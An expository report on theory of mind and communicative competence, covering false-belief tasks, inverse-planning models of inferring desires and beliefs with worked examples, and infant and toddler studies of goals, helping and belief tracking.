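# Intuitive psychology and communicative competence as learned models of other people's needs and aims

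## What intuitive psychology and communicative competence are

Intuitive psychology is the everyday ability to explain and predict people by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Communicative competence is the ability to say and understand what fits the situation, the listener and the purpose, beyond knowing the grammar of a language. Philosophers and psychologists have done most of the work on the first, linguists and anthropologists much of the work on the second. In ordinary life the two are hard to pull apart, because a listener who wants to know what a speaker is getting at has to form some view of what the speaker wants and knows. More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence have begun to ask how much of either ability language models have acquired. (A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text; its developers then usually train it further to answer people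 helpfully.)

### The guest and the last bus

At ten to eleven, a dinner guest asks his host, "Is there a bus after eleven?" The host knows that the bus company has cancelled the last one. "No" would answer the question truthfully and completely as worded, but the guest would still have to work out how else to get home. So the host tells him about the cancellation and offers him a lift.

Almost everything she acted on was unsaid. The guest has a desire to get home tonight. He probably believes that a late bus normally runs, and he doesn't know that tonight's is cancelled. (Unlike a belief, knowledge has to be true.) He may also have formed an intention, which is neither a desire nor a belief. The philosopher Spaulding points out in *What is Mindreading?* that someone who intends to do something has settled whether to do it, and therefore expects to do it, whereas a person can want to do something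 without ever intending to. The guest might love to stay until two in the morning but intend to catch the bus.

His aim is what he is trying to bring about, which is being at home tonight, and catching the bus is only a step towards it. The cancellation defeats his intention to catch the bus but not his aim, so a lift would help him and a copy of the timetable would not. A need is what would serve a person's ends or welfare, whether or not they ask for it or know it. The guest needs another way of getting home, but he doesn't know this, so he could hardly have asked for one. Needs and desires can also conflict, as when a guest who has drunk too much wants his car keys but needs a taxi.

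Then there is the communicative intention, which is whatever the speaker means the listener to recognise from the utterance. The guest means the host to recognise that he would like to know whether he can still get home by bus. He may have other things on his mind that he would rather she missed, for instance that he has found the evening long. Both are states the host might infer, but only the first is part of what he is telling her. (The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic analysis of this difference.)

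The host could have misunderstood the guest. If he had been expecting his sister on the late bus, the right response to the same six words would have been to phone the sister, and the offer of a lift would have puzzled him. The host can't tell from the words alone which he needs, so she also considers the hour, who is asking, and what she thinks he already knows.

### The two terms

Philosophers mostly call intuitive psychology "folk psychology". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) also lists the names commonsense psychology, naïve psychology and belief-desire psychology. The standard term in the empirical literature is "theory of mind", meaning the capacity to attribute mental states to people to make sense of what they do. Some researchers prefer "mindreading" because, as Spaulding explains, "theory of mind" seems to imply that people use a theory.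 This report uses "theory of mind" without that implication.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the capacity has three minimum requirements on the usual reading. A person must be able to attribute attitudes (the guest *believes* something, *wants* something), attribute their contents (he believes that a bus leaves after eleven and wants to be at home), and understand how the attitudes relate to one another. This understanding lets the host expect that a guest who wants to get home and believes there is a late bus will soon go to the bus stop.

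Beliefs and desires are the core of intuitive psychology, though probably not the whole. Spaulding argues that people also rely on character traits and stereotypes, and that they reason differently depending on whether they want to be accurate, be quick or protect their own side. If the host thinks this guest is too polite to ask for a lift, she is using a trait to decide why he asked his question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that beliefs and desires are poor explanations of habits, fast skilled movement, and much of what people do out of strong feeling.

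Dell Hymes, a linguist and anthropologist, coined the term "communicative competence" in 1966 in reaction to Noam Chomsky, who had separated linguistic competence (what a speaker knows of the language) from performance (what the speaker does with it). Hymes thought this notion of competence was too narrow. Someone who knows a language also knows when to speak, when to keep quiet, and which grammatical sentences would be rude, odd or useless at that moment. He set out to study that knowledge through ethnography, by observing how particular communities talk. Communicative competence includes grammar, but a host who parsed the guest's question correctly, said "No", and went back to the washing-up would have shown little of the rest. Pragmatics is the field that studies the rest, including how context and a speaker's purposes determine what an utterance conveys beyond its literal meaning.

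### What it means to call them models

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who introduced the phrase "theory of mind", chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because people use them to predict behaviour. "Model" fits for the same reasons. A person with a model of someone else represents that person's hidden states, infers them from what she sees and hears, and uses them to predict behaviour in new situations.

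A model differs from a rule of thumb, such as offering a lift whenever a guest mentions late buses. That rule would have worked tonight, but it would fail with a guest whose sister is coming to collect her. It also wouldn't help the host with a guest who never mentions buses but keeps looking at the clock and then at the rain. With a model, the host can change one hidden state, keep the others, and get a new prediction. If nobody tells tonight's guest about the cancellation, she can predict that he will walk to the stop, and if somebody does, that he will ring for a taxi. If he turns out to live next door, she can infer that the bus was not for him.

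Inference in the other direction, from behaviour to mind, is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as an inverse problem, in which the observer must infer causes from effects that several causes could have produced. The person asking about the bus might want to go home, be waiting for a sister to arrive, or be interested in timetables. The observer needs background knowledge to narrow down these possibilities.

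Communicative competence also involves a model in this sense. The hidden states are what the speaker intends to convey and what the listener already knows, the evidence is the wording and the setting, and the predictions are about how someone will take a remark. For example, the host could foresee how a bare "No" would be taken.

Marc Slors, a philosopher cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, warns against what he calls the model-model fallacy, in which a researcher uses a theory-of-mind model to describe some social behaviour and then assumes that the person was running that model. The description may fit, and be useful, even when something simpler produced the behaviour. Philosophers also disagree about what the hidden states are. Jerry Fodor took beliefs and desires to be real inner items that cause action. Daniel Dennett held that attributing them means taking an "intentional stance", a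 quick way of predicting a complicated system, and that beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity. Intuitive psychology can be called a model on either view, since on both people infer the states and predict from them.

### From a chimpanzee to Sally and Anne

Premack and Woodruff asked whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had a decade of experience with cognitive tests. They showed her four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were too high, too far outside the bars, or behind a box, which in one film was weighed down with cement blocks. The trainer paused each film before the end and gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. He then left the room so that he could not give away the answer. Sarah put her choice beside the television and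 rang a bell to call him back.

Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks, perhaps because she was so strong that she saw no need to unload the box. In further films, the man was locked in a cage, shivering beside a broken heater, or unable to play an unplugged phonograph. Sarah again consistently picked the right photographs, such as the one of a key for the cage.

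The chimpanzee wasn't simply matching objects, since the bananas, box, rope and sticks appeared in all four of the first scenes. Premack and Woodruff thought that she attributed to the man both a purpose and knowledge of how to achieve it. But they took seriously the possibility that she was completing familiar sequences, since she had climbed and reached for distant things all her life, and they admitted that the first experiment could not show which explanation was right. They had not yet run most of the experiments that might have.

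Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, was among those whose replies were printed with the paper. He and other commentators raised a difficulty that *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains clearly. Suppose one animal knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another searching for food. It may correctly expect the other to look in the basket just because the chocolate is there, without considering what the other believes. An observer who assumes that everybody sees the world as she does will predict people very well for as long as they share her view. Sarah's films have the same weakness, because the key she picked for the man really does open cages.

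The two ways of predicting give different results when the other party is mistaken. Someone with a false belief acts on that belief, so an observer who considers only the actual situation will predict the wrong action. Dennett therefore proposed testing whether the subject can predict an action that rests on a belief the subject knows to be false. The idea came to him at a puppet show in 1964, according to *An Intellectualist Fossil*, Neurodiving's notes to a podcast interview with him. He also concluded from the show that such tests should look for spontaneous reactions such as laughter and should not depend on verbal questions, whose results he thought impossible to interpret. Psychologists adopted the false-belief test, but for a long time they did not take up his suggestion to look for spontaneous reactions.

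Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner created the first false-belief task for children in 1983, using a story about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate from one cupboard to another while he is out. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task so that children with autism could take it, and their version became the standard one. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her chocolate. The correct answer is the basket.

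The experimenter also asks control questions, typically where the chocolate was at the beginning and where it is now. Without them, the test answer would be hard to interpret, because a child who never noticed the move would say "the basket" and be right by accident, and a child who forgot where Sally put the chocolate might say "the box" for reasons unrelated to beliefs. A child passes by answering the controls correctly and saying that Sally will look in the basket. Most children start to manage this at around four, and those who fail usually get the controls right.

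Spaulding describes passing the false-belief test as sufficient evidence that a child has the concept of belief, but not as necessary, since a child may fail for other reasons. Bloom and German point out that the child must follow two characters through a story, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is about where Sally *will* look, not where she ought to. They also object that theory of mind covers far more than false belief. At the dinner party, for example, the host had to notice that a man was ignorant of something, work out what he was after, and do something about it while he stood in front of her. She never had to predict a search in the wrong place, and the child in the test only has to watch Sally, not respond to her.

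### Theory, simulation or mechanism

Three classic accounts describe what people do when they use this ability. According to theory-theory, they apply general principles about things nobody can see, as scientists do. One such principle might be that a person who wants something, and believes that a certain act will bring it about, tends to perform that act unless something stands in the way. The host uses this principle to reason backwards from the question to the wish, and forwards from the wish to the bus stop. Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and others also hold that children arrive at these principles much as scientists arrive at theirs, by collecting evidence and revising what doesn't fit, and that each child constructs the concept of belief in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that other theory-theorists replace the list of principles with flexible models that a person adjusts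 to the case.

Simulation theorists hold that the host understands the guest mainly by using her own decision-making, not a theory. She imagines wanting to go home and not having heard about the bus, sees what she would decide, and attributes that decision to him. Premack and Woodruff considered a similar explanation of Sarah's choices, which they called empathy. They suggested testing it by changing the actor, which should make no difference if Sarah picks whatever she herself would do. They also saw that the distinction between empathy and theory of mind might blur, because imagining being a three-year-old requires knowing something about what three-year-olds know, and that looks very much like theory of mind.

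The modular account attributes the ability to a specialised mechanism that handles little besides agents and their attitudes. Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, calls it ToMM, for "theory of mind mechanism". He takes it to be innate, and fast enough to keep up with a conversation. In his example, a two-year-old sees his or her mother talking into a banana and is not confused about bananas or telephones. Leslie explains this by proposing that ToMM builds a description with four parts: an agent (mother), an attitude (pretends), a real thing the attitude concerns (this banana), and a content (that it is a telephone). If "believes" replaces "pretends", the same structure represents a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia classifies such mechanisms under theory-theory because many of their proponents suppose that the module contains a theory. A module does not have to be innate. Cecilia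 Heyes argues that people acquire theirs from their culture, roughly as they acquire reading.

Even the innate mechanism Leslie proposes leaves children a great deal to learn, and he describes it as a source of learning about minds. It supplies the concepts of pretending and believing before the child knows much about anything, and the child then learns what particular people pretend and believe. In Gopnik's account, children start with less and have to discover that beliefs exist.

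## Working out what someone wants from what they do

Whatever concepts children start with, people have to learn that a particular neighbour prefers coffee to tea, and much of their evidence is what the neighbour does. The same behaviour fits several states of mind, as with the guest's question about the bus. Inverse planning is a precise account of how people might narrow down the possibilities. On this account, observers infer goals and beliefs by asking which ones would have made the observed action a sensible choice.

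### A theory of choice, run backwards

The observer first needs a forward model, which predicts what a person would do given certain desires and beliefs. A common version is:

P(action | desire, belief) ∝ exp(b × utility)

The left-hand side is the probability that someone with this desire and this belief takes the action. Utility is how much the person expects to value the outcome, minus how burdensome she expects reaching it to be. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To turn the right-hand side into probabilities, the observer calculates exp(b × utility) for every available action and divides each result by the total.

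Suppose a street has two shops. The near one sells tea and takes 1 unit of effort to reach, and the far one sells coffee and takes 2. A person's preferred drink is worth 5 units to her and the other drink is worth 3, and b is 1. A coffee lover gets 5 − 2 = 3 from the far shop and 3 − 1 = 2 from the near one. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4, she goes to the far shop with probability 20.1/27.5, or 0.73. A tea lover gets 4 from the near shop and 1 from the far one, so she goes to the far shop with probability 0.05.

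Now a neighbour sets off for the far shop. Bayes' rule turns the forward model round:

P(desire, belief | action) ∝ P(action | desire, belief) × P(desire, belief)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the observer thought each state of mind was before seeing anything. If coffee lovers and tea lovers seemed equally likely, the probability that the person is a coffee lover after one trip is 0.73 divided by the sum of 0.73 and 0.05, or about 94%.

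The extra walk provides much of the evidence that the person prefers coffee. If the shops swapped stock, so that coffee was closer, a trip for coffee would make it only 78% likely that the person was a coffee lover, because a tea lover would settle for the nearer drink more than a quarter of the time.

The number b measures how rational the observer assumes people are. At b = 0, people choose at random, so the observer learns nothing from the trip and the odds stay even. At 0.2, they lean only slightly towards the better option, and the trip makes "coffee lover" 61% likely. At 3, they hardly ever take the worse option, and the probability rises above 99.9%. An observer who overestimates how carefully people choose will therefore infer too much from a single trip.

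A single number, b, is also a crude summary of how people fail to choose the best action. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) points out that the formula includes how good an action is but not how hard it is to discover. Someone might go to their favourite spot when the route is obvious, and settle for their second choice when the route is just as short but hard to work out. An observer who relies on b alone can't explain the difference and may conclude that the person's tastes have changed.

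So far the neighbour has known which shops are open. The observer could also consider a third kind of person, a tea lover who wrongly believes that the near shop is shut. She expects a utility of −1 from the near shop, because she would walk there for nothing, and still expects 1 from the far shop, so she goes to the far shop with probability 0.88.

| Who the walker might be | Utility, near shop | Utility, far shop | Chance of going far | Prior | After one far trip |
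|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee lover | 2 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Tea lover, correctly informed | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tea lover who thinks the near shop is shut | −1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The observer gave the mistake only a 10% chance at the start, but now gives a one in four chance that the walker prefers tea. The observer cannot separate a desire from a belief by seeing one action. Assuming a more rational walker doesn't help much. As b rises, the informed tea lover is ruled out, but the other two become certain to go far, so the observer gives them probabilities of roughly 82% and 18%, in proportion to their priors.

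More evidence can separate them. If someone tells the walker that the near shop is open and she still goes to the far one the next day, the probability that she is a coffee lover rises to 98%, because a tea lover with the right information would very probably have stayed close to home.

### Following the last step

An observer could also use a simpler method, learning that people tend to want what they reach for or walk towards. On this cue-based view, the observer infers a goal directly from visible features of the movement, without considering how much effort it takes or what else the person could have done. This would usually work, so testing which method people use requires situations in which the two give different answers.

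Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used simple mazes to study how people infer goals from actions. Sixteen volunteers watched a dot, which the experimenters introduced as an intelligent alien, travel towards one of three goals, A, B or C. A wall stood in its way, solid in some mazes and with a gap in others. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

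The researchers compared these ratings with three inverse-planning models and a cue-based rule. One planning model had a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change along the way, and the third allowed a stop before the final goal. Under the rule, the goal was whatever the alien had most recently moved towards. The changing-goal model matched people's average ratings best, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But the rule came second, at 0.96, ahead of the model with stops (0.93) and the model with one fixed goal (0.82). So on most of the animations, looking at the last step gives about the same answer as inverse planning.

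The disagreement lay in a few cases. In one, the alien goes around a wall that has a gap in it, and its latest steps lead equally well to A and to B. Viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal. The shortest way to B ran through the gap, so an alien heading for B would have gone through it. The rule can't produce this answer because it uses only the alien's latest movement, and the evidence is a route the alien didn't take earlier.

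In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal model again did slightly better than the rule (0.95 against 0.91), while both fixed-goal models fell below 0.6. In a third, 23 people watched complete journeys and predicted the next one from a new starting point. Here the model with stops did much better than the others, at 0.96 against 0.54 or less. The same logic applies to everyday journeys. A man who takes a roundabout way home once may be wandering, but he is going to the bakery if he passes it whether he sets out from the office, the station or his sister's house.

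A different version of the model performed best in the third experiment, which weakens the result a little. The researchers kept the principle of efficient choice throughout but had to change the range of goals it applied to. Inverse planning makes predictions only when combined with an assumption about what people might want, and the theory does not supply that assumption.

### Looking for a lunch that isn't there

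The maze models could not account for mistakes, because they assumed that the alien knew the whole layout. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs. In its scenario, a student leaves his office to find lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

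Viewers concluded that he likes Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was round the corner. No Mexican truck appears in the scene. The two conclusions depend on each other. If Korean had been his favourite, he would have stopped at once, and if he had wanted Lebanese, he would have stayed when he found it. His detour makes sense only if he was looking for the Mexican truck and thought it might be round the corner.

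The full model computes what the student can see from each position, updates his beliefs, and then applies the same kind of choice rule as in the two-shop example. Across 73 scenarios, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with sixteen people's judgements of his desires and at 0.78 with their judgements of his beliefs. In a simpler version where the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. In another where walking took no effort, they fell to 0.75 and 0.10.

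They also built a stronger cue-based rival, with ten adjustable weights linking the student's movements to people's ratings. It did worst on desires (0.62) but equalled the full model on beliefs (0.77). However, its belief predictions fell into two clusters with hardly any variation within each, so it got the broad division right and little else. A second experiment gave stronger evidence for the full model, asking 176 people to infer the locations of three hidden food carts from how a customer searched for them. The full model applied the same theory of how people choose to this new task and reached 0.91. The cue-based model reached 0.61, even though the researchers had given it 48 new weights for this task alone.

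Some of the model's fits are less impressive than the headline numbers suggest. The 73 scenarios fall into seven broad types, and the model predicted desires well because it distinguished between these types. Within a type, its finer predictions about desires added nothing measurable. The study also left out five scenarios in which the student's behaviour was inconsistent with rational choice, the very cases a rational-choice account would have struggled to explain.

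A close fit between the model and viewers' judgments also does not show that viewers carried out these calculations. To assume so would be Slors's model-model fallacy. Baker and colleagues claim only that people's conclusions about beliefs and desires constrain one another as they do in the model. They suggest that people might reach these conclusions by easier steps, such as settling on a desire first and then asking which belief would fit it.

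### Costs, rewards and what they reveal

A person's choice depends on what she likes and on the costs of each option. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people of all ages understand one another this way. Observers assume that others choose whatever promises the greatest reward after costs, and that they won't pursue a goal whose costs exceed its rewards. Observers can then use someone's choice to infer her preferences if they know the costs, or the costs if they know her preferences.

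Their experiments with five-year-olds show both directions. In the first, a puppet took crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. Counting choices would give a tie, but the children said the puppet preferred crackers, which it chose when the distances were equal.

In the second, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and the other liked both equally. The cookies sat on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers. Neither puppet had tried to climb and both had done the same thing, so the children had to work out why a puppet that preferred crackers would take cookies.

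Four-year-olds can also infer ignorance. Two puppets each picked a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one said "yuck". The children worked out that this puppet had never encountered these fruits. People act on the rewards they *expect*, so a choice somebody immediately regrets is better evidence about what she knew than about what she likes.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves some ambiguity. The neighbour who walks to the far shop may care little for coffee and simply enjoy the walk, in which case the observer has mistaken a reward for a cost. They suppose that people first assume actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and look for other explanations only when that one fails.

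They also stress that the calculus describes how people assume others choose, which may differ from how others actually choose. Economists have long known that real choices often break the rules of utility theory. The assumption can still work well for someone crossing a room to fetch a biscuit, where the effort is easy to see, but it can mislead an observer about someone choosing a pension.

### What babies expect of a reaching hand

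The experiments on adults don't show how early this ability begins. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra looked for its simplest ingredient, the expectation that people will act efficiently. In their best-known design, babies repeatedly watch a shape hop over a barrier to reach another shape. Once they lose interest, the experimenters take the barrier away. Babies then look longer if the shape keeps hopping than if it goes straight across, even though the hopping is familiar. Researchers usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise. According to Baker and colleagues, babies between six and twelve months old show this kind of expectation and can infer the goal, the action or the surroundings from the other two.

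Gergely and Csibra called this the teleological stance. On their account, the babies need only relate an action to a visible goal and the obstacles in the way, without any idea of what goes on in a mind. The maze models have the same structure, so they describe the teleological stance and mindreading equally well.

A study by Gergely and colleagues counts against the even simpler explanation that babies just expect things to take the shortest path. Babies watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head. They copied this odd method more often if her hands had been free than if they had been occupied. With free hands she could have done it the easy way, so she presumably had some reason for using her head. Path length doesn't explain this difference. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues nevertheless think nobody has yet shown that infants have a single general sense of cost, since that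 would take experiments that set distance, time and effort against one another. Liu and Spelke (2017) also treat the origins of the ability as an open question.

Other experiments test whether babies connect a person with a particular object. Amanda Woodward showed six-month-olds a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys, and then swapped the toys' positions. The babies looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new place. They had apparently registered which toy the hand reached for and not just where it went.

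Looking times measure how babies react after an event, but dealing with other people requires anticipating what they will do. Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014), in *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, tracked the eyes of forty babies of around fifteen months. Half of them saw a woman grasp a toy, and half saw her touch it with the back of her hand. The toys then changed places, and she raised her hand and held it still between them. Babies who had seen the grasp looked ahead to the same toy in its new position 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Babies who had seen the back-of-hand touch did so 55% of the time. Predictions based on the toy also took longer than predictions based on its old location.

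In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012) showed nine-month-olds a cartoon fish that swam behind a disc and came out towards one of two toys. The babies' looking times depended on which toy the fish approached, as Woodward's results would suggest, but their anticipatory glances did not. If anything, the glances followed the place where the fish had gone before. In a second experiment with older children, the two measures agreed only after the third birthday.

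Speed may explain much of the conflict. Daum's fish was out of sight for less than a second, while the woman's hand hovered for five seconds. If goal-based predictions are slow, as Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward found, a baby may know what someone wants but fail to use that knowledge in time. Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward also suggest that a cartoon animal is harder to predict than a person. Their evidence is not strong, though, because the difference between their two groups of twenty babies only just reached significance on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed test.

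A defender of the cue-based view could also point out that a grasp is itself a visible cue. Babies do use such cues. In *Looking Ahead*, Ambrosini, Reddy and colleagues (2013) filmed a woman reaching towards a large ball and a small one, placed so close together that at first only the shape of her hand showed which she wanted. Six-month-olds looked at the large ball about a quarter of a second before she touched it when she opened her whole hand, but they did not look ahead when she prepared to pinch the small one. By ten months, babies looked ahead to either ball.

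The babies who were better at picking up small things with few fingers were also better at using the woman's hand shape to anticipate her action, even after the researchers allowed for age. Babies may therefore learn to read an action partly by learning to do it, as a simulation theorist would expect, although some other development could lie behind both skills. Learning what a pinch is for is consistent with both inverse planning and the use of cues. The clearest evidence against an explanation based on cues alone still comes from the puppet and food-cart experiments, with five-year-olds and adults.

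A baby can recognize efficient action or another person's preferred toy without understanding that someone else's tastes can differ from her own. In 1997 Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik tested whether toddlers understand this, using crackers and raw broccoli. Most of the toddlers liked the crackers better. An experimenter tasted both foods, showed delight at one and disgust at the other, and then held out her hand for some. Fourteen-month-olds tended to give her crackers even when she had preferred the broccoli, while eighteen-month-olds tended to give her the food she had liked.

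The study's replication record is less secure than its fame suggests. Ted Ruffman and colleagues re-examined the task in 2018 and questioned whether passing it shows that a child understands that desires vary from person to person. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues credit eighteen-month-olds with this understanding, but that age is best treated as provisional.

### What people ask for and what would help them

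Unlike the woman in the broccoli study, who asked for food, people often don't ask for what they need. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello put eighteen-month-olds in a room with an adult who ran into small difficulties, such as dropping a marker he couldn't reach or walking into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full. Of 24 toddlers, 22 helped at least once, usually within the first few seconds, before he had looked at them or mentioned the problem. He offered no reward. In control trials he threw the marker down on purpose, and the toddlers were less likely to fetch it.

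The marker also ended up on the floor in the controls, so a child who just liked handing things to adults would have picked it up there too. These children responded to whether the man had lost the marker or got rid of it, which depends on what he was trying to do.

Toddlers also seem to consider how hard it is for someone to help. In a study that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, two-year-olds watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another succeed only after several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer. The difficulty of the task could explain its refusal, but not the skilled puppet's.

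A request can also be a poor guide to what would help. Alia Martin and Kristina Olson (2013) had an adult ask three-year-olds for a particular object, such as a cup to pour water into, when that cup was broken and an intact one was available. The children often gave her the intact cup instead. They were more willing to give her the broken one when she wanted it for something the damage didn't affect, such as cutting shapes out of dough, so they were not simply avoiding broken things.

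Asking for a cup is an action, so the child can interpret it in the same way as the trip to the far shop. Perhaps the adult wants this very cup, or perhaps she wants to pour water and hasn't noticed the crack. Knowing what the cup is for makes the second explanation much more likely. But a three-year-old could manage this without attributing a mistaken belief to the adult, just by knowing that she wants to pour water and that cracked cups leak.

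In all these cases the helper served an aim the other person already had. The man wanted his marker and the woman wanted to pour her water. A guest who has drunk too much and asks for his car keys is a harder case. His host can correctly infer from the request that he wants to drive home, but must still decide whether to help him do it.

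## Keeping track of what someone knows and believes

Some predictions require thinking about beliefs, though replacing a cracked cup may not. Suppose a guest hangs his coat in the hall and goes out to the garden, and his host then carries it up to the bedroom, out of the dog's reach. She knows the coat is upstairs, but to predict where he will go when he wants to leave, she has to know where he thinks it is.

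### A second record

The host needs a record of what the guest has seen and heard, separate from her own. He hung the coat up himself and was outside when she moved it, so her record of him should still place it in the hall. She should change that record only when evidence reaches him, such as when his wife tells him about the dog, and not when his wife mentions the dog while he is still in the garden. By combining the record with his aim, the host can predict that if he wants to go home and thinks his coat is in the hall, he will walk to the hall.

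She can go wrong at any point. She may fail to notice that he is outside and so assume he saw her take the coat upstairs. She may notice, but mix her own knowledge into her record of what he knows, so that the bedroom seems the obvious place for anyone to look. She may miss his wife's remark and tell him something he already knows. Or she may have the record right but not use it, waving him towards the stairs without thinking because she is saying goodbye to somebody else.

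A child who wrongly says that Sally will look in the box may have failed to notice that Sally was away, lost track of what Sally believes, or kept track of it but answered from the child's own belief. Much of the debate about when children understand belief is about which of these mistakes they are making.

Passing the false-belief task can be ambiguous too. Recognising that the guest doesn't know where his coat is takes less than working out where he thinks it is, because the host only has to notice that he didn't see it being moved. A child could use the rule that people who haven't seen something get it wrong, which Ted Ruffman discussed in 1996. With only two places to choose from, a child using that rule will say that Sally will look in the basket, and so will pass without working out what she believes. Adding a third, empty container would expose the rule, because there would then be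 two wrong places and the rule doesn't favour either.

### What preschoolers understand, and in what order

In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled the results of 178 studies of false-belief tasks. At two and a half, children answered wrongly more than 80% of the time. They reached 50% correct at about three years and eight months and kept improving. The youngest children weren't guessing, because guessing between two places would have made them wrong only half the time. They consistently said that the person with the false belief would look where the object really was.

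Children made this change earlier in some countries than in others, but everywhere they went from below chance to above it. Some versions of the task were easier, such as those in which somebody moved the object to trick the absent person. The easier versions helped younger and older children by similar amounts and didn't lift the youngest above chance. Wellman and his colleagues concluded that children's concepts change during the preschool years, and that awkward tests alone can't explain the results.

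In another task, a child says that an egg carton contains eggs, then opens it and finds a pen. When the experimenter asks what she thought was inside before she opened it, a three-year-old will usually say a pen. Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington used a similar task in the 1980s. It is harder to dismiss as a test of following stories, because there is no absent character and the child is wrong about her own belief, which she stated a minute earlier.

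Understanding false belief is one step in a longer sequence. In 2004 Wellman and David Liu gave a set of short tasks to 75 children between about three and six and found that the tasks had a consistent order of difficulty.

| Task | What the child has to understand | Children who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | Two people can want different things | 95% |
| Diverse beliefs | Two people can think different things about the same situation | 84% |
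| Knowledge access | Someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what it holds | 73% |
| False belief | Someone can be wrong about what is in a familiar container | 59% |
| Hidden emotion | Someone can feel one thing and show another | 32% |

Four in five children fitted the order exactly, passing every task up to some point and failing every task after it. The diverse-beliefs task may be so much easier than the false-belief task because the child never finds out who is right. She has to keep two opinions apart, but neither conflicts with a fact she knows. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, also describes a gradual progression from basic desires to false beliefs.

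Children in China, Japan and Singapore tend to understand knowledge access before diverse beliefs, the reverse of the usual order in North America, Europe and Australia. Chinese parents emphasise knowing when they talk with their children, while American parents emphasise thinking, which may explain the difference. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between countries that differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, the reversal makes it unlikely that all children acquire these two ideas on one fixed timetable.

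Older children also learn to handle beliefs about beliefs, called second-order beliefs. Suppose Sally looks back through the window and sees Anne moving the chocolate, and Anne doesn't notice her. Sally will now look in the box. But Anne thinks that Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket, so Anne will expect her to look there. To predict Anne's surprise, a child has to distinguish what Anne thinks Sally believes from what Sally actually believes. Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer found in 1985 that children begin to manage such stories at around six or seven. Longer chains, in which one person wonders what a second thinks a third wants, keep getting easier into adulthood.

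### The evidence from infants

The psychologists Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon challenged this timetable in 2005 with a test that didn't require children to answer questions. Fifteen-month-olds watched an adult hide a toy in one of two boxes. In the crucial trials, the toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. The babies looked longer when she reached into the box that held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had left it. If longer looking means surprise, they had expected her to act on a false belief, more than two years before most children can say where Sally will look.

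Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tested whether children predict what a person will do before she acts. In *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, they tracked the eyes of 25-month-olds watching a film. A woman stood behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet put a ball in one box, a light came on and a chime sounded, and the woman reached through the window above that box. After two of these trials, the woman turned away and the puppet removed the ball from the scene. The light and chime came on again, and the researchers recorded which window the toddlers looked at.

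The last scene had two versions. In one, the woman saw the ball go into the left box and then the right before she turned away, so she should have reached to the right. In the other, she saw it go only into the left box, and the puppet moved it to the right and then removed it behind her back, so she should have reached to the left. A toddler who looked at the last place the ball had been would look right in both versions, and one who looked at the first place would look left in both, so either habit would succeed in only one version. Most of the twenty toddlers in the analysis looked to the correct side, and for years researchers cited the study as key evidence that infants track beliefs.

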